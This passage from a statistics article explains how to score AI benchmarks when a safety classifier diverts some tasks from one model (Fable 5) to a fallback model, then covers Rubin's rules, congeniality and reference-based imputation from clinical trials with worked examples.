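Counting diverted tasks as failures puts Fable 5 slightly behind Opus 4.8, at 15.1% against 15.8%. On untouched tasks, Fable 5 is one task behind GPT-5.5. The range in the last row is so wide because nobody knows how Fable 5 would have done on the other 51 tasks. We can't learn much about that from the lower pass rate on diverted tasks, because those tasks could be harder or Opus 4.8 could be weaker. With so few tasks, the difference could also be chance, since it is about 5 points with a standard error of about 7.

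### Comparisons that depend on the safeguards

Tessl, a company that sells software for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both models completed, which is close to a principal stratum estimand. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl notes that the comparison leaves out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks would be 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then be ahead if it averaged more than about 32 points on the extra 26 tasks, a threshold far below its average on the other 917.

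A score for the deployed system can also go out of date without any change in the underlying model's skill. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later released it again with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released system scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, down about ten points. The score fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve debugging with data from running systems, but by only two points on the benchmark's other group of tasks. Mercor blames the safeguards. A published score for the deployed system should therefore include the date or version of the safeguards as well as the model's name.

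Some later comparisons do label the fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the release of Claude Opus 5, quotes Artificial Analysis scores of 61 for Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5 "with fallback". The label shows that the 60 belongs to a pair of models. The gap is only one point, so the order could easily change under another estimand.

### When is the fallback's answer data, and when is it an assumption?

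If the score describes the deployed system, the 51 diverted tasks have no missing results to impute. Opus 4.8 took over, the run ended and the grader checked the files. The nine passes are observed results, just like the 23 on untouched tasks, so the evaluator can apply the ordinary formula to all 152 tasks. This gives a score of 21.1% with a standard error of 3.3 points. How well Fable 5 would have done on the 51 tasks is irrelevant, because customers with this setup would get the fallback too.

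An evaluator who instead wants to know what Fable 5 could have done by itself might assume that it would have solved as many of the 51 tasks as the fallback did. The score is still 21.1%, but nine of the passes are now assumed rather than observed. If Fable 5 would really have solved 20 of the 51, its score would be 28.3%. Running Opus 4.8 on those tasks a hundred more times would show very precisely how well Opus 4.8 does, but it wouldn't make the assumption about Fable 5 any safer.

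Diverted runs aren't a clean record of the reference model's ability, because they can include the first model's work. Anthropic explains that when a classifier stops a streamed response partway, the fallback continues from the text already written. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback for about an hour. If one request is blocked early in a run, Opus 4.8 can therefore end up doing most of the work, including steps that Fable 5 would have been allowed to do. An evaluator who wants to impute from the reference model should use separate runs in which that model did the whole task.

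Evaluators can keep the two uses apart because the logs record which model produced each response. The current format of Anthropic's system also records the policy area behind a switch whenever the classifier reports one, although Inspect's manual describes this information as unavailable.

In an intermediate case, the product sends refused requests to the reference model, but the evaluator tested it with this fallback turned off. The deployed system's results on the refused tasks are then missing, and the evaluator could fill them in with the reference model's results on the same tasks. This is imputation, but the assumption is modest, because the reference model would have answered those requests in the real product.

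This is the closest match to how trial statisticians use reference-based imputation, which draws missing outcomes from the distribution seen in a reference group. Nansereko, Wolbers and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of the causal reference-based model for missing data*, explain that it is a common choice for treatment policy estimands when patients stop taking a drug and then miss later visits. These patients still have a level of pain in week 12, even though nobody measured it. Since they no longer take the drug, it is reasonable to suppose they feel much like patients who never took it. Nansereko and colleagues still call this a strong assumption that the observed data can't confirm.

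An evaluator who uses the method to estimate what the target model could have done alone is answering a hypothetical question instead, and the medical reasoning doesn't apply. Stopping a drug removes at least part of its effect, so the untreated group is a sensible guide. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the block doesn't change the model's abilities or make them resemble those of Opus 4.8.

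## How do Rubin's rules work, and what is congeniality?

Rubin's rules are easy to apply, but they can go wrong when the imputed outcomes rest on different assumptions from the final calculation. Congeniality means that these assumptions agree.

Rubin proposed the method in 1977 for missing incomes in a government survey, according to slides published by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS). In the original division of labour, as described in *Multiple Imputation*, a review of the field by Murray (2018), a statistical agency fills the gaps and releases several completed datasets. Outside researchers then analyse each one with ordinary methods and combine the answers. An agent benchmark could work the same way if its operator published completed tables of results and other people calculated scores from them.

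### The procedure, step by step

In the 500-task example, 400 runs finished, 240 of them successfully, and 100 failed. We assume for now that the failures are completely at random, like those from a rate limit, and that the evaluator imputes the missing outcomes from the target model's own results. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a plausible value for whatever the imputation model has to estimate. Here that is only the success rate. The finished runs suggest 60% with a standard error of 2.4 points, so most draws fall between 55% and 65%.
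2. Draw the missing outcomes. Each of the 100 failed runs becomes a success with the probability drawn in step 1.
3. Analyse the completed table as if all 500 results were real, and record the score and its variance (the square of the standard error).
4. Repeat the first three steps $M$ times and combine the results.

Five rounds might go like this, with invented draws:

| Round | Success rate drawn | Successes imputed for the 100 failed runs | Score on all 500 tasks |
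|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 64 | 60.8% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 55 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 61 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 66 | 61.2% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 54 | 58.8% |

Write $\hat\theta_j$ for the score in round $j$ and $W_j$ for its variance. The pooled estimate is the average score,

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat\theta_j,$$

which is 60.0% here. Its variance comes from two quantities, the average variance within the completed datasets and the variance between their scores:

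$$W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} W_j, \qquad B = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\hat\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2.$$

Rubin's variance is

$$T = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B.$$

In the five rounds, $W$ is 0.00048 and $B$ is 0.000114, so $T$ is about 0.000617 and the standard error is 2.5 points.

Five scores give only a rough idea of $B$, so the interval uses a $t$-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. Its degrees of freedom, which set how fat the tails are, come from the formula

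$$\nu = (M-1)\left(1+\frac{W}{(1+1/M)\,B}\right)^2.$$

This gives 81 degrees of freedom here, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 1.99 and the interval is 55.1% to 64.9%. The formula can return more degrees of freedom than there are observations, and in 1999 John Barnard and Rubin published a correction for small datasets. The correction lowers 81 to 67, which hardly changes the interval.

With a very large number of rounds, the chance element in $B$ disappears and it is possible to calculate the result exactly. The number of imputed successes varies for two reasons. Even if the success rate were known to be 60%, 100 random outcomes would have a variance of $100 \times 0.24 = 24$. The rate also changes from round to round, with a variance of 0.0006, which adds $100^2 \times 0.0006 = 6$. Dividing the total by $500^2$ turns counts into rates:

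$$B = \frac{24+6}{500^2} = 0.00012, \qquad W = \frac{0.24}{500} = 0.00048, \qquad T = 0.0006.$$

The variance from the 400 finished runs alone is $0.24/400$, which is also 0.0006. The evaluator therefore has the same interval, and the same score, as someone who dropped the failed runs. This result is correct and avoids the false precision of single imputation.

Imputation is more useful when the evaluator knows something about the failed runs and can draw each missing outcome from runs of the same type. In the earlier example, this would mean knowing which failed runs needed a graphics processor.

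### Why the two variances add up

Rubin derived the rules from Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution. The distribution after seeing the data is the posterior, and its variance measures the remaining uncertainty. Let $\theta$ be the true score, $Z_{\text{obs}}$ the observed results, $Z_{\text{mis}}$ the missing ones and $Z_{\text{com}}$ the two together. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the uncertainty about $\theta$ into two parts:

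$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid Z_{\text{obs}}) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid Z_{\text{com}}) \mid Z_{\text{obs}}\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[\theta \mid Z_{\text{com}}] \mid Z_{\text{obs}}\big).$$

The first part, which $W$ estimates, is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator had all 500 results, averaged over the possible values of the missing ones. The second part, which $B$ estimates, is how much the best estimate would vary depending on how the missing runs turned out.

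The extra $B/M$ accounts for the error from using a finite number of imputations. *Why and when multiple imputation works* warns that leaving it out makes intervals too short when $M$ is small. Researchers traditionally used 3 to 10 imputations, but the textbook now suggests more, such as 50, which reduces the term to 2% of $B$.

The split also shows how much the missing runs matter. In the 500-task example, $B$ is 20% of $T$, the same as the share of runs that failed. If 400 of the 500 runs had failed, $B$ would be 80% of $T$. According to the textbook, when $B$ is more than 50% of $T$, the imputation model influences the final result more than the analysis of the completed data does.

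### Proper imputation

Drawing imputations at random isn't enough to make the rules work. Rubin called imputations "proper" if they meet certain conditions, which Murray reduces to three essential ones. All three concern what would happen if the same 500 runs took place but different ones went missing.

Suppose 300 of the 500 runs would have succeeded, and an outage erases the results of 100 of the 500, chosen at random. Over many such outages, the pooled estimate should average 60%, the score from the complete table. $W$ should average 0.00048, the variance the evaluator would have calculated from that table. $B$ should match the actual variance of the pooled estimate from one outage to the next. The success rate among 400 runs picked at random from the 500 has a variance of $(0.24/400) \times (100/500) = 0.00012$, so the procedure passes.

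An evaluator who skipped step 1 and used 60% in every round would violate the last condition. $B$ would be only 0.000096, because the draws would not reflect the uncertainty in the 60% estimate. With 100 failed runs, coverage would fall only from 95% to 94.5%. But if 400 of the 500 runs had failed, the evaluator would draw 400 outcomes from a rate estimated on just 100. Rubin's variance would be 0.00086 instead of the correct 0.0024, and coverage would be about 76%. Murray points out that many sensible-looking procedures have this flaw, including drawing replacements directly from the observed cases.

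Whether imputations are proper depends on the estimand and on why the data are missing. If the failed runs are timeouts on hard tasks, the same draws are improper, because the pooled estimate is too high on average. In 2003 the statistician Nielsen argued that Bayesian draws do not generally produce proper imputations.

### Fay's criticism and Meng's reply

The derivation shows that $T$ is a sensible measure of uncertainty within one Bayesian model, but not that $T$ equals the repeated-sampling variance, which determines coverage. In the early 1990s the survey statistician Robert Fay produced cases where the two differed. Xie and Meng (2017) explain in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* that this criticism was serious because the rules could fail even when both the imputation model and the analysis were correct.

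Xiao-Li Meng argued that an imputation model and an analysis can each be correct and still not fit together. *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (Meng, 1994) calls an analysis "uncongenial" to an imputation model if it can't be derived from that model. Meng saw this as a normal result of dividing the work, since an agency often knows things about its data that outside researchers don't. He also argued that the standard rules usually work better for those researchers than their own analyses of the incomplete data, which often depend on unrealistic assumptions about why the data are missing.

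Xie and Meng restate congeniality as two conditions. Let $\hat\theta(Z_{\text{com}})$ and $W(Z_{\text{com}})$ be the estimate and variance that the analyst calculates from a completed dataset. The superscript $A$ marks a Bayesian model that stands in for the analyst's method, and $I$ marks the imputer's model. The first condition is

$$\hat\theta(Z_{\text{com}}) = E^A(\theta \mid Z_{\text{com}}) \quad\text{and}\quad W(Z_{\text{com}}) = \mathrm{Var}^A(\theta \mid Z_{\text{com}}) \quad \text{for every } Z_{\text{com}}.$$

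In words, there is a Bayesian model that would give the same estimate and the same variance as the analyst's method, whatever the completed data looked like. The analyst doesn't have to be a Bayesian or to have such a model in mind. The second condition is

$$P^I(Z_{\text{mis}} \mid Z_{\text{obs}}) = P^A(Z_{\text{mis}} \mid Z_{\text{obs}}) \quad \text{for every } Z_{\text{mis}}.$$

This means that the same Bayesian model, given the observed data, would predict the missing values with exactly the probabilities that the imputer used.

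If both conditions hold, Rubin's rules reproduce the analyst's own Bayesian answer. With many imputations, the pooled estimate is

$$\bar\theta = E^I\big[\hat\theta(Z_{\text{com}}) \mid Z_{\text{obs}}\big] = E^A\big[E^A(\theta \mid Z_{\text{com}}) \mid Z_{\text{obs}}\big] = E^A(\theta \mid Z_{\text{obs}}).$$

The middle step uses both conditions, and the last step holds for any probability model. The law of total variance gives the corresponding result for $T$.

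The 500-task example meets the conditions. In the Bayesian model, every run has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand. Given 300 successes in 500 runs, the posterior has a mean of 59.96% and a variance of 0.000477, while the analyst's formulas give 60% and 0.00048. These small gaps don't matter because the posterior and the formulas only need to agree in large samples (Bartlett and Hughes, 2019, *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*). The draws from steps 1 and 2 are the model's predictions for the 100 failed runs.

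The same imputations can be congenial to one of the analyst's calculations and uncongenial to another. In an example from Xie and Meng, the imputer and the analyst agree that the data follow a normal curve with a known spread. The imputations are congenial if the analyst estimates the centre of the curve with the average, but not if the analyst uses the median. Yang and Kim (2015), in *A note on multiple imputation for method of moments estimation*, mention a similar problem with averages and proportions. For example, if an evaluator imputed the running times of crashed runs, the imputations might suit the average running time but not the share of runs that took less than ten minutes.

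### When is Rubin's variance too large?

Yang and Kim give a formula that shows which way the error goes. Let $\hat\theta_{\text{com}}$ be the score the evaluator would have got if no run had failed. The true variance of the pooled estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{com}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{com}}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{com}},\ \hat\theta_{\text{com}}).$$

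$W$ estimates the first term and $(1+1/M)B$ estimates the second. Rubin's rules omit the third term, the covariance, which measures whether the error from imputing tends to rise or fall with the complete-data score. $T$ is right if the covariance is zero, too small if it is positive, and too large if it is negative, because the two sources of error then partly cancel.

In the congenial case, the covariance is zero because two effects cancel. Lucky finished runs make the complete-data score high and the imputed outcomes too high. If the failed runs would have been lucky, the complete-data score is also high, but the imputed outcomes are too low. Information from elsewhere can stop these effects from cancelling.

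Suppose a benchmark has 100 Java tasks, which all finish, and 200 Python tasks, of which a random 100 don't finish. The target model's true success rate is 60% in both languages. The imputer knows that the two rates are equal, perhaps from earlier tests, and fills the Python gaps using all 200 finished runs. The analyst calculates the Python score in the usual way from all 200 Python results, observed and imputed, without using the equality of the rates.

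The Java runs help to estimate the Python rate, so the imputer has in effect given the analyst extra data. The true variance of the Python score is 0.0015, compared with 0.0024 from the 100 finished Python runs alone. But Rubin's variance is 0.0021, which is 40% too large, and the 95% interval has about 98% coverage. This happens because the analyst's variance formula doesn't account for the fact that the Python and Java rates are equal.

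Something similar can happen in medical research when researchers impute first and decide afterwards which patients to include. Mark Giganti and Bryan Shepherd study this in *Multiple Imputation Variance Estimation in Studies with Missing or Misclassified Inclusion Criteria* (2020). They used records from a group of HIV patients, only some of which had been checked for mistakes. The checked records served to impute corrected values for the others, and the corrected values then determined who belonged in the analysis. An alternative variance formula by James Robins and Naisyin Wang gave a variance 29% smaller than Rubin's for the main estimate. (By coincidence, the true variance in the Python example is also 29% below Rubin's.)

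One dataset can't show which formula is right, so Giganti and Shepherd also ran a simulation. Rubin's 95% intervals covered the true value too often, and the problem got worse as they imputed more records and excluded more patients. The Robins–Wang intervals did much better. Giganti's 2018 dissertation, *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Error-Prone Electronic Health Records*, reports a version of the simulation with eight numbers of checked records, from 500 to 4,000, and ten inclusion rules, from admitting everyone to admitting only patients with very high values. It attributes the excess coverage to $W$, which depends only on the patients in the final analysis, not on how much data went into the imputations. An evaluator who imputes failed runs using a whole benchmark and then reports the score for one category of tasks faces much the same problem.

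Trial statisticians face the same problem with jump to reference, which assumes that patients have the same average outcome as the reference group after they stop a treatment. *Comment on "Analysis of Longitudinal Trials With Protocol Deviations"* points out that the imputer assumes more than the analyst does.

An interval that is too wide is acceptable by Rubin's standard, which sets only a minimum for coverage. Meng showed that the rules meet this standard under certain kinds of uncongeniality. Xie and Meng add a practical defence, which the Python example illustrates. Rubin's rules give a standard error of 4.6 points, which is more than the true 3.9 but less than the 4.9 that the analyst would get by dropping the failed runs. The analyst therefore gets a better interval without knowing what the imputer knew.

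This is a good defence for someone who receives a completed dataset and can't learn how it was made. It is weaker for an evaluator who both imputes and analyses the data, because they know about the equal rates and could use them in the analysis too. In this example, relying on Rubin's variance loses as much precision as discarding 29% of the runs.

### When is Rubin's variance too small?

The defence also assumes that the error always goes in the safe direction. Suppose the analyst in the last example reports the plain average of the Java and Python scores, as a leaderboard might do to give each category equal weight. The imputations are the same as before, but Rubin's variance is now too small:

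| What the analyst reports | Rubin's variance | True variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python score | 0.00210 | 0.00150 | 98% |
| Average of the Java and Python scores | 0.00113 | 0.00128 | 93% |

The imputed Python outcomes partly reflect chance variation in the Java runs. If the Java runs go unusually well, both scores rise, but the analyst's formula treats the scores as independent. Xie and Meng use an example of this form to show that variance estimates can be large enough for each of two quantities but too small for their sum.

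In another of their examples, the missing values have the same average as the observed ones but a different spread. The imputer knows this, while the analyst gives every value equal weight. If 20% of the values are missing, Rubin's variance is 16% too small when the missing values have half the variance of the observed ones, and 32% too large when they have twice the variance.

A more likely mistake with agents is to forget which task a run belongs to. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks five times and loses two of each task's five runs to outages. Differences in task difficulty account for half of the variation in the results. The analyst allows for this by computing the standard error from the 100 task averages, but the imputer ignores the tasks and gives every failed run the overall success rate of 60%.

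The imputed runs make hard tasks look easier and easy tasks look harder, so the task averages vary too little and $W$ is too small. $B$ is also too small, because the imputer treats the 300 finished runs as independent. Rubin's rules give a standard error of 3.3 points instead of the true 4.0, and coverage is about 89%. The score is still right on average. *Imputation strategies for missing binary outcomes in cluster randomized trials* reports the same effect in simulated trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment. Imputation that ignored the groups gave variances that were too small and could make a chance difference look real.

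*Comparison of imputation variance estimators* tested Rubin's rules in four common situations where the models were wrong or didn't fit together. The variance estimate was substantially too large in some and too small in others. Murray, summarising older work, says the error is usually an overestimate and has little effect on coverage unless a lot of data are missing. The invented examples are consistent with both, because some of the variances are badly off but the coverage is seldom far from 95%.

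Xie and Meng generally advise the imputer to assume as little as possible. Suppose the imputer in the language example had filled the Python gaps from Python runs alone. The estimated success rate over all 300 tasks would then have a variance of 0.00133, which Rubin's rules would estimate correctly. Pooling the 200 finished runs would give a slightly smaller variance, 0.0012, but only by assuming that Java and Python have the same success rate. If the true rates were 60% for Java and 40% for Python, pooling would give about 50%, while imputing from Python runs alone would give the correct 46.7%.

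### A wrong variance and a wrong estimate

The imputer who assumed equal rates would have a more serious problem if the true rates differed. Suppose the target model's true rates are 60% on Java and 40% on Python, and the analyst wants to estimate the difference. If the imputer fills in the 100 missing Python results at the pooled rate of 50%, the Python score comes out at about 45%, and the estimated difference shrinks from 20 points to 15.

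Rubin's variance for this gap is about 70% too large. With 300 tasks, the extra width happens to make up for the error in the estimate, and the 95% interval still covers the true gap about 94% of the time. With 3,000 tasks and the same share of failures, coverage falls to about 31%, because the interval is narrower but the estimate is still 5 points off. Guarantees that Rubin's intervals will be wide enough depend on the imputer's assumptions being true, a condition Xie and Meng state explicitly.

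Murray quotes Jerome Reiter as finding that very low coverage comes more often from bias in the estimate than from an error in the variance. *The Role of Congeniality in Multiple Imputation for Doubly Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) gives an example of such bias. It covers methods for estimating treatment effects that use two models, one for who gets a treatment and one for the outcome, and that normally need only one of them to be right. If the imputation model leaves out variables that either model uses, the estimated effect can be biased even when both models are right.

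Congeniality does not prevent bias, because it only requires the imputer and the analyst to agree, and they may agree on a false assumption. In the earlier timeout example, only 20 of the 100 failed runs would have succeeded, so the true score is 52%. An evaluator who assumes throughout that the failed runs are like the finished ones gets a pooled estimate of 60% with a variance of 0.0006. The resulting interval, 55.2% to 64.8%, does not contain the true score, and in repeated studies such intervals would contain it only about one time in ten.

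The error doesn't show up in $B$, because $B$ measures how much the imputed datasets differ from one another, and they all come from the same assumption. With a thousand more imputations, the evaluator would estimate $B$ more precisely, but the score would stay at 60%.

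## Why are Rubin's intervals too wide after imputation from a reference group?

In the example with Java and Python tasks, the imputer used a fact that the analyst ignored, and Rubin's variance for the Python score was too large. Imputation from a reference group usually has the same mismatch. James Carpenter, James Roger and Michael Kenward proposed the method for clinical trials in 2013. Within a year, others pointed out that Rubin's variance was larger than the repeated-sampling variance. Statisticians still disagree about whether that is a fault.

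### How trials fill in outcomes after patients stop treatment

Suppose the painkiller trial compares a drug with a placebo and measures pain from 0 to 100 after 4 and 12 weeks. Some patients stop taking the drug after week 4 and never come back. If the statistician assumes that their results are missing at random, the imputations come from drug patients with similar scores at week 4, who mostly kept taking the drug. That suits a hypothetical estimand, in which the dropouts carried on with the drug. A treatment policy estimand instead needs the pain of people who are no longer taking it. (Carpenter, Roger and Kenward called the two "de jure" and "de facto", according to *Handling drop-outs which imply a change of treatment* (2015).)

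The best evidence would come from patients who stopped the drug but still attended their visits. There are often too few of them, as Noci, Gower-Page and Wolbers explain in *rbmi*, the specification of a software package for trials. Methods that rely on these patients can lose a lot of statistical power when fewer than half of the outcomes after stopping are available. Reference-based imputation is an alternative if patients who stop the drug probably fare much like the control group.

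Imputing from a reference group is also easy to explain. Other methods require a number, such as how many points worse the dropouts are than the usual prediction, and clinicians may have no idea what number to give. A doctor can judge the assumption that dropouts did as well as placebo patients after stopping treatment. But published trials often describe the method badly. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation*, which covers reference-based methods and those that shift the imputed values by a chosen amount, found complete details in only 5 of the 16 trials that used them.

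The imputer first fits a normal distribution to each group's scores, with an average for every visit and correlations between visits. For each patient who drops out, the imputer then chooses a sequence of averages and draws the missing scores, based partly on how far the patient's earlier scores were from those averages. Jump to reference uses the drug group's averages until the patient stops and the placebo group's averages afterwards. Copy reference uses the placebo group's averages throughout, as if the patient had never taken the drug.

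Suppose average pain is 40 in the drug group and 60 in the placebo group at both visits. A patient who is 10 points below average at week 4 tends to be 5 points below average at week 12. One drug patient scores 30 at week 4 and then stops:

| Assumption | Average used for week 4 | Average used for week 12 | Patient's expected score at week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 40 | 40 | 35 |
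| Jump to reference | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Copy reference | 60 | 60 | 45 |

The imputed scores vary randomly around the values in the last column. Copy reference favors the drug more because it treats the patient as a placebo patient who was doing unusually well, 30 points below average, and half of that advantage carries over to week 12. Jump to reference counts only the 10 points by which she beat other drug patients. With only one measurement per patient, there is no history to carry over and the two methods are the same.

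White, Joseph and Best (2019) note in *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis* that the original proposal had no formal justification. *Comment on "Analysis of Longitudinal Trials With Protocol Deviations"* (2014), which White wrote with Shaun Seaman and Finbarr Leacy, had already identified the method's hidden assumption that, given a patient's earlier scores, the decision to stop is unrelated to how much pain the patient would have had later. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the people who stop are those whose pain was going to get worse anyway. Jump to reference gives them the average pain of placebo patients, which is too low, so the useless drug appears to work. This biases the estimate, but Rubin's intervals are too wide even when the assumption is true.

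### Bartlett's proof

Bartlett (2021), in *Reference-Based Multiple Imputation*, explains why with the simplest possible trial, in which each patient has a single outcome. Suppose that every placebo patient finishes and that a share $\pi$ of the drug group drops out. The drug patients who finish have an average outcome of $\mu_a$. The imputer assumes that the dropouts have the same average as the placebo group, $\mu_r$. The drug therefore has no effect on the dropouts, and its average effect on everyone assigned to it is

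$$\theta = (1-\pi)(\mu_a-\mu_r).$$

The analyst uses a simpler method. They subtract the placebo group's average from the drug group's average in the completed dataset, ignoring who dropped out.

The imputations and the analysis are congenial only if both fit one Bayesian model. Bartlett therefore writes down a model, called the embedding model, that includes the imputer's assumption, and works out how $\mu_r$ would be estimated under it if the dropouts had been measured. The estimate would combine the dropouts with the placebo patients, because the model assumes that both groups have the same average.

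In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, 40 patients in the drug group drop out. The drug patients who finish average 40 points of pain, the placebo patients average 60, and the dropouts would have averaged 55 if measured. With the complete data, the analyst would calculate a drug-group average of 46 and an effect of −14 points. The embedding model would average the 100 placebo patients and the 40 dropouts together, because none of them are benefiting from the drug. That average is 58.6, so the model would estimate the effect as $0.6 \times (40-58.6)$, or about −11.1 points. The two methods give different estimates from the same complete data, so the imputations and the analysis are uncongenial.

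Their variances differ too. If pain scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and the drug has no effect, the analyst's complete-data variance is 2.0, while the embedding model's is 0.86. The embedding model's variance is smaller because the model fixes the effect on 40 of the 100 drug patients at exactly zero.

With the dropouts unmeasured, however, the two methods give the same estimate. Imputation fills in an average of 60 for the dropouts, so the drug group averages $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 60 = 48$ and the effect is −12 points. The embedding model gives $0.6 \times (40-60)$, which is also −12. Rubin's rules therefore give the right estimate under the assumption, but Bartlett shows that both parts of their variance are too large. The variance within completed datasets comes from the analyst's formula, and the variance between them reflects random scatter in the imputed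 outcomes that the embedding model would mostly leave out.

The error is easiest to see when nearly everyone in the drug group drops out. The estimated effect is then close to zero, whatever happened to the few who finished, and it would be close to zero again if someone repeated the trial. The true variance is therefore also close to zero. Seaman and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which every drug patient stops. All the imputed outcomes then come from the placebo distribution, and with enough imputations the estimated effect is exactly zero in every trial, so its true variance is zero. But the imputed data still contain two groups of 100 people with ordinary variation in their outcomes, so Rubin's rules give a standard error of 2 points.

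### Where the extra width comes from

The one-outcome trial is simple enough to work out both variances for any dropout rate. Let $n$ be the number of patients in each group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their outcomes, and suppose the drug has no effect. With many imputations, the variance within completed datasets is $2\sigma^2/n$ and the variance between them is $\pi(1+\pi)\sigma^2/n$. Their sum is Rubin's variance:

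$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(2+\pi+\pi^2).$$

The estimate is $(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the drug patients who finish and the placebo patients, so its true variance is

$$V = (1-\pi)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\pi)n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\pi)(2-\pi).$$

Rubin's variance is too large by $4\pi\sigma^2/n$. With 100 patients per group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors are:

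| Share of drug group that stops | True standard error, jump to reference | Rubin's standard error, jump to reference | Standard error, missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 1.85 | 2.45 |

A 95% interval from Rubin's rules has about 98.5% coverage when 20% of the drug group stops and 99.9% when 40% stops.

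Rubin's rules omit a covariance that accounts for all the excess variance. In the congenial case, chance variation among the finished cases and among the missing ones has effects that cancel. With jump to reference, the imputed outcomes depend on the placebo patients. If these patients happen to have high scores, the imputed scores rise, but the difference between drug and placebo falls. The effects from the finished and missing cases are both negative here, so they add instead of cancelling, and each contributes half of the excess.

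The placebo patients' scores affect the answer twice, because they serve both as the comparison group and as the source of the imputations. The excess width is much smaller with methods that don't impute from them. Seaman and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with four measurements per patient, in which 20% of the drug group stopped halfway. When the drug had no effect, coverage was 98.4% for jump to reference, 97.7% for copy reference, and 96.1% for a method that carries forward the drug group's own last average. For jump to reference, the true standard error was 0.66, but Rubin's rules gave 0.83. The standard error with complete data was 0.78, so the estimate varied less when some data were missing and imputed than when all the data were available.

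### How large is the error in realistic trials?

Bartlett also simulated a different kind of trial, with 250 patients in each group and a count of how often some medical event happened to each of them over a year. Patients dropped out at random from both groups. He filled in the events they would have had after leaving and repeated each setting 5,000 times. The effect is on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect and about −0.69 means that the drug halves the event rate. For jump to reference, the results were:

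| True effect of the drug | Patients who finish | True standard error | Rubin's standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.044 | 0.047 | 1.06 |
| None | 40% | 0.036 | 0.052 | 1.45 |
| Halves the event rate | 91% | 0.049 | 0.053 | 1.09 |
| Halves the event rate | 40% | 0.034 | 0.060 | 1.75 |

Rubin's standard error is only slightly too large when few patients drop out. The gap grows with more dropout because the true standard error falls as data disappear, while Rubin's rises. Copy reference borrows less information from the reference group, and its ratios of Rubin's standard error to the true one under high dropout were lower, at 1.33 and 1.52. Bartlett also tried a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the patients and imputes each new sample. Its standard errors were within 2% of the true ones in every setting.

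If Rubin's standard error is 1.45 times the true one, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate will have a rate of only about 0.4%, but it will also miss more drugs that work. Jump to reference already shrinks the estimated benefit. In Bartlett's high-dropout setting, the drug that halved the event rate appeared to reduce it by only a third, because the imputed part of the year followed the placebo group's rate. Rubin's rules then give this smaller estimate an interval that is 75% too wide.

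Newer simulations with other outcomes show the same problem. Nansereko and colleagues simulated a diabetes trial in which half the patients stopped treatment. Under jump to reference, Rubin's standard error was 0.150, the true standard error was 0.097, and coverage was 99.7%. When only 20% stopped, Rubin's standard error was 0.131, the true one was 0.115, and coverage was 97.4%.

Burger (2026), in *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for bounded longitudinal outcomes*, simulated trials of 100 patients with scores from 0 to 63, the range of a common depression questionnaire. About 40% of the final scores were missing. Rubin's standard error averaged 2.75, while the true standard error was 1.58. Coverage was again 99.7%. With no missing scores, the true standard error would have been 2.24.

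### The case for Rubin's variance

In a 2014 reply to Seaman and colleagues, Carpenter and colleagues accepted that Rubin's variance differed from the repeated-sampling variance, but argued that the repeated-sampling variance was the wrong one to report. Trials mostly used reference-based imputation for sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the main result depends on an assumption about the missing data. Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the variance from a sensitivity analysis should be no smaller, on average, than the variance from complete data. According to *Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data*, they argued that borrowing from the reference group produces an artificial gain in information.

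Cro, Carpenter and Kenward (2018), in *Information‐anchored sensitivity analysis*, turned this into a precise principle. By information they mean one divided by the variance that the analysis reports. Missing data normally reduce it, and a sensitivity analysis is information anchored if it loses the same share as the primary analysis:

$$\frac{I_{\text{observed, primary}}}{I_{\text{complete, primary}}} = \frac{I_{\text{observed, sensitivity}}}{I_{\text{complete, sensitivity}}}.$$

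In the one-outcome trial with 40% dropout, the complete-data variance is 2.00. A primary analysis that assumes the data are missing at random has a variance of 2.67, so it keeps 75% of the information. Jump to reference with Rubin's variance of 2.56 keeps a similar 78%. With the true variance of 0.96, it would keep 208%, so a trial that lost 40 patients would appear to provide about twice as much information about the drug as one that lost none.

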